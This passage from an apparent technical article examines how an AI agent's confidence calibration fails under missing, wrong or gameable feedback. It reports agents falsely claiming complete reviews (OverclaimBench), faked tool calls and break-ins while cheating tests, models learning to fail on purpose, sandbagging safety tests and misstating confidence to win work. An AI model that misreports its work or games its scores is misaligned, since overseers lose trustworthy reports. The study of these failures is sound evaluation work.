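Telling the agents about the update barely helped, raising success from 46% to 50% with complete documentation. Placing an instruction to read the documentation next to the request raised success to 99%, but the same instruction left success at 25% when the documentation was incomplete. Having the agent read back the stored result and fix any mistakes raised success to 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation, but took more than twice as many model calls as the same task with valid experience. When the service returned the saved entry after every change, success rose from 45% to 79% with fewer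 additional calls. Some agents still didn't correct the entry after seeing that it was wrong.

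## What if the feedback is missing, wrong or open to manipulation?

A correction can be no more reliable than the outcomes used to learn it. An agent gets outcomes only for tasks it attempts, and those outcomes may be wrong. An agent that benefits from a good calibration score may also find ways to get one without stating its true chances of success.

### Outcomes only for attempted tasks

Lenders face the same gap, because a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) uses this example to explain *selective labels*, outcomes that appear after only one of the possible decisions. With a threshold of 80%, the agent in the running example declines every test-writing task, so it never sees the outcomes that would show its 70% estimate is too low.

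Early bad luck can cause the same problem. Suppose the agent starts on a new task type, upgrading software libraries, where its true success rate is 75%. Its initial estimate is 70%, which is given the same weight as ten observed outcomes. A success gains 1 and a failure loses 1.5, so the threshold for attempting a task is 60%.

| Upgrades so far | Estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7/10 = 70% | Attempt |
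| 1 failure | 7/11 = 64% | Attempt |
| 2 failures | 7/12 = 58% | Decline from now on |

The agent now declines every upgrade, although each would gain it 0.375 on average. Two failures at the start happen only 6% of the time, but a bad run later can have the same effect. About 17% of agents in this position will eventually stop accepting upgrades and never learn that they were wrong.

An overconfident agent, by contrast, keeps attempting tasks and so keeps getting evidence that can correct it. If the true success rate on upgrades were 50%, the same agent would attempt them until its estimate fell below 60%. That would take about 13 attempts on average and lose about 3.3 in total. The agent that stopped too early loses more than that after nine declined upgrades, and its losses keep growing.

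### Occasional trials and weighting

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to learn only from the cases that scored above the threshold. The simplest alternative is to also attempt a few that scored below it. Suppose the agent still attempts one upgrade in ten, chosen at random, after its two failures. A single success raises its estimate to 8/13, or 62%, and it resumes normal work. If the true success rate is 75%, returning to normal work takes two or three trials on average, during which about 25 upgrades come up.

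If the true rate were 50%, each trial would lose 0.25 on average. Running trials on a copy of the project, or only where a tested backup exists, reduces the damage from failures. But low-stakes tasks may be easier, so success on them may be weak evidence about harder ones.

Random trials also make it possible to correct the record for the tasks the agent skipped. In the earlier record of 100 migrations, the agent succeeded on 78% of the 50 small databases and 22% of the 50 large ones. Suppose it had attempted all the small ones but only a random ten of the large ones, with 39 and 2 successes. Its record would show 41 successes in 60, or 68%. To correct this, we divide each outcome by the chance that the agent attempted that task. The chance was one in five for a large database, so each of those outcomes counts five times:

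(39 + 5 × 2)/(50 + 5 × 10) = 49%

This estimate is close to the true 50%, but its standard error is about 7 points, compared with 4 if the agent had attempted all 100. One more success on a large database would raise the estimate by 5 points.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on two assumptions to recover a single answer from such data. One is that, among tasks that look alike in the record, the decision to attempt a task is unrelated to how it would turn out. This fails if a user gives the agent only the migrations that look easy, based on information missing from the record. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that nobody can adjust for factors they can't observe.

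The other assumption is that every kind of task has a real chance of being attempted. A strict threshold breaks this assumption because the tasks it rules out are never attempted, and no weighting can make up for outcomes that don't exist. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when the record contains every relevant factor. It proposes adding data based on decisions that experts make consistently. For an agent, this could mean recording a failure for any migration that all experienced engineers would refuse, but the record would then contain any mistake those engineers share.

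### Feedback on the chosen model only

MARGIN, the method that updates its corrections after every outcome, shows how much missing outcomes can matter. Armstrong ran a version of the earlier tests in which, once the questions changed, only the model with the highest corrected confidence got feedback. These are the expected calibration errors (ECE) over all the models' answers, in points:

| Change of questions | Feedback on every model | Feedback on the chosen model |
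|---|---|---|
| HumanEval to BigCodeBench | 13.0 | 46.5 |
| MBPP to BigCodeBench | 11.9 | 41.8 |
| Science to business | 2.9 | 9.1 |
| School to competition mathematics | 3.5 | 9.2 |

The other five methods had even higher errors under this restriction, at least 55 points after the change from HumanEval. Without correction, the error was 67 points.

Some of the damage comes from having less data. The nine models shared at most 144 outcomes on BigCodeBench, so each had about 16 instead of about 130. With 16 outcomes, a correction closes only about half the gap between an old success rate and a new one. The coordinator's choices may have added to the damage, because a model it rarely chose kept an outdated correction. Giving feedback to one random model per task would separate these two effects, but Armstrong didn't test that. Armstrong suggests exploration, periodic checks of the other models'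 answers and statistical adjustment as remedies, but didn't test those either.

### When the grader is wrong

Suppose a grader passes every successful migration but also passes 20% of the failures. Of 100 migrations, 50 succeed and 50 fail, and the grader passes 10 of the failures. The record then shows a success rate of 60%. In general, if the grader passes a share a of failures and rejects a share b of successes,

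apparent success rate = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

where p is the true rate. With a = 0.2 and b = 0, the error is largest where the agent fails most:

| Task type | True success rate | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Test-writing | 90% | 92% |
| All migrations | 50% | 60% |
| Migrations of large databases | 22% | 38% |

An agent that states 70% on migrations now looks overconfident by 10 points instead of 20. Collecting more outcomes makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. A proper scoring rule doesn't correct it either, because it rewards the agent for predicting the grader's verdict. Training with this grader would teach the agent to state 60%. Damani and colleagues found that grading errors in mathematics could be large enough to make training unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly.

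A small audit can correct the success rate. If the grader never rejects good work, a person needs to check only the runs it passed. If they check a random 30 of the 60 passes, they will find about 25 real successes, which gives a corrected rate of 60% × 25/30 = 50%. The audit adds a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

Automatic tests cover only what their writers thought to check. A test that counts the rows in a new database will pass a migration that scrambled their contents. Tests can also fail correct work. Armstrong dropped four of 148 BigCodeBench tasks because their reference solutions did not work under the fixed test conditions.

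Some failures appear late. A migration may pass every check today and corrupt a report at the end of the month. If half of all migrations fail, and half of those failures look fine at first, an unrevised record will show a 75% success rate instead of 50%. MARGIN stores each stated confidence until the outcome arrives, and Armstrong's evaluation leaves unknown outcomes out instead of counting them as failures. But leaving them out is safe only if successes and failures take equally long to appear. If failures enter the record at once and successes enter after a month without complaints, the record for the most recent month will contain only failures. Waiting a month before recording either outcome avoids this bias but slows correction.

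A grader that shares the agent's errors can do more harm than one that errs at random. Suppose the agent states 90% confidence in each of ten migrations, and five fail because it dropped the time zone from every date. If a grader built on the same model misses four of those failures, the record will show nine successes, and the agent will look perfectly calibrated when it was overconfident by 40 points. This is a real risk with reviewers built on the agent's own model, since those that Kaddour and colleagues tested greatly overestimated the finished code.

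### Why an agent's own report can't serve as the outcome

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents said they had done with logs of what they did. Its test, OverclaimBench, has five file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files in a task fit into each model's context. The test counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the output of the agent's tools.

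In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its report was misleading: it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. A language model classified the reports, using the log of which files the agent had read. These are the results for four of the 12 models and for all of them together:

| Model | Runs with every file read | Incomplete runs: claimed to be complete | Incomplete runs: gap not mentioned | Incomplete runs: gap admitted |
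|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

If someone had recorded each review as complete unless the agent reported a gap, the recorded completion rate would have been 87%, when the true rate was 32%. In the grading formula, the agent's report acts as a grader that passes 80% of failures.

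The false claims also hid problems from users. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that read every file missed 32% of the defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%. Those that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

The rates probably overstate how often this happens in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined them mainly on Claude Opus models. Agents read more files when they had to delegate parts of the work to other agents, but depending on the model, 83–100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading.

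Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for appearing to complete tasks, though they did not test this. They note that OpenAI had tried to reduce false claims in an earlier model by rewarding it for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The three GPT-5.6 models, which came later, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

Even a sincere report from the agent would be a poor record of the outcome, because it comes from the same beliefs as the stated confidence. An agent that wrongly thinks its migration worked will state 95% confidence and also report success. Comparing the confidence with the report shows only whether the agent is consistent, and it can be consistent even if every migration fails.

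The outcome should therefore come from something the agent can't alter, such as independent tests, the state of the database or a protected log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models. The investigation looked at agents that broke into outside systems while trying to cheat on a test. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

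### Ways to game a calibration score

An agent can improve some calibration scores without becoming more informative. The table shows whether the Brier score prevents this, either alone or when subtracted from a reward for success, as in the training method of Damani and colleagues.

| Strategy | Does the Brier score prevent it? | Does success minus Brier prevent it? | Evidence that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
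| State the average on every task | Yes | Yes | Proof that ECE rewards it |
| Choose only easy tasks | No | No | Argument only |
| Predict failure, then fail | No | Yes | Observed in small models during training |
| State 100% when failures appear late | No | No | A human forecaster's comment |
| Misstate confidence to influence the decision | No | No | Argument only |

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that replacing every forecast with the average forecast never raises ECE, whatever the outcomes. In the earlier record of 20 migrations, forecasting the average of 70% every time would have lowered ECE from 25 to 20 points, because errors in opposite directions would have partly cancelled. But the Brier score would have risen from 0.23 to 0.29, correctly showing that the forecasts were worse.

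An agent can get a worse ECE by stating its true chances of success than by giving the same number for every task. Suppose the true chances on 100 tasks are all different and lie between one third and two thirds. If the agent states each one exactly and every number gets its own bin, its ECE is at least 33 points, because each outcome is 0 or 1 and so is at least a third away from the stated chance. If it states 50% for every task, its ECE is about 4 points. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) describes a similar problem for forecasts made one after another, where a forecaster can get a lower error than they would by reporting the true probabilities.

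Hartline and colleagues propose a measure that removes this incentive. It splits the forecasts into two bins at a boundary, squares the total error in each bin, adds the squares and averages the sums over all possible boundaries. An agent gets the lowest expected score by reporting the true probabilities. But an agent that always states its overall success rate scores almost as well on a large record, so the measure doesn't replace the Brier score as a test of useful forecasts.

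No scoring rule of this kind stops an agent from choosing easy tasks. An agent that always states the true probability has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 on test-writing and 0.25 on migrations. Avoiding migrations improves its average without making its forecasts any better. Someone else should therefore choose the tasks, or the score should compare the agent with a constant guess for each task type.

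Some rewards do teach a model to predict failure and then fail. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters using different rewards. This table shows its accuracy on questions about supplied texts, some of which lacked the necessary evidence:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
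|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Success minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Success minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Success plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

By the end of training with such rewards, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Doubling the Brier penalty can make a right answer earn less than a wrong one. At 10% confidence, a right answer earns 1 − 2 × 0.81 = −0.62, and a wrong one earns −0.02. If the model has a probability p of being right and reports it honestly, its average reward is p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is below 50%, so the model does better by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0. With a single Brier penalty, the average reward for honest reporting is p², which is never negative.

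A flawed reward doesn't always have this effect. On one set of mathematics problems, doubling the penalty barely changed accuracy, even on hard problems that the model usually got wrong, but on another set accuracy fell almost to zero. Tan and colleagues leave open when the problem appears. These were small models answering questions, and their behaviour came from the reward, so the results don't show that an agent would plan to fail.

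A model might also deliberately score below its ability on a safety test. Barkan and colleagues argue that overconfidence makes this easier to detect. Suppose an agent believes it can solve 70% of the tasks, can really solve 50%, and wants to score 35%. If it tries on only half the tasks, it will expect to score 35% but will actually score 25%. Better calibration would help it hit its target.

An agent can also exploit outcomes that arrive late. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) quotes a leading forecaster on a question that could earn many points soon if the answer was yes. A "no" would probably take five years to be confirmed, by which time the forecaster would no longer care about the score. An agent would have the same incentive to overstate its confidence if its failures were discovered only after the scoring period, because every scored outcome would be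 a success and stating 100% would always earn the best score.

An agent may also have an interest in the decision its forecast influences. Suppose its true chance of completing a migration is 50%, and the user requires at least 60% before assigning it the work. Stating 60% adds only 0.01 to its expected Brier penalty, so even a small benefit from getting the work would outweigh the penalty for overstating its chances. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for human experts with such interests.

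Scoring only the attempted tasks can have the opposite effect. An agent whose true chance of success is 70% expects a Brier penalty of 0.21 if it goes ahead, but none if it states 59% and the user declines. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes a solution, which is to base the reward mainly on the user's gain or loss and add a small proper score. In this example, the task is worth 0.25 to the user on average, so if the calibration penalty is capped at 0.25, the agent does best by stating 70% and doing the work.
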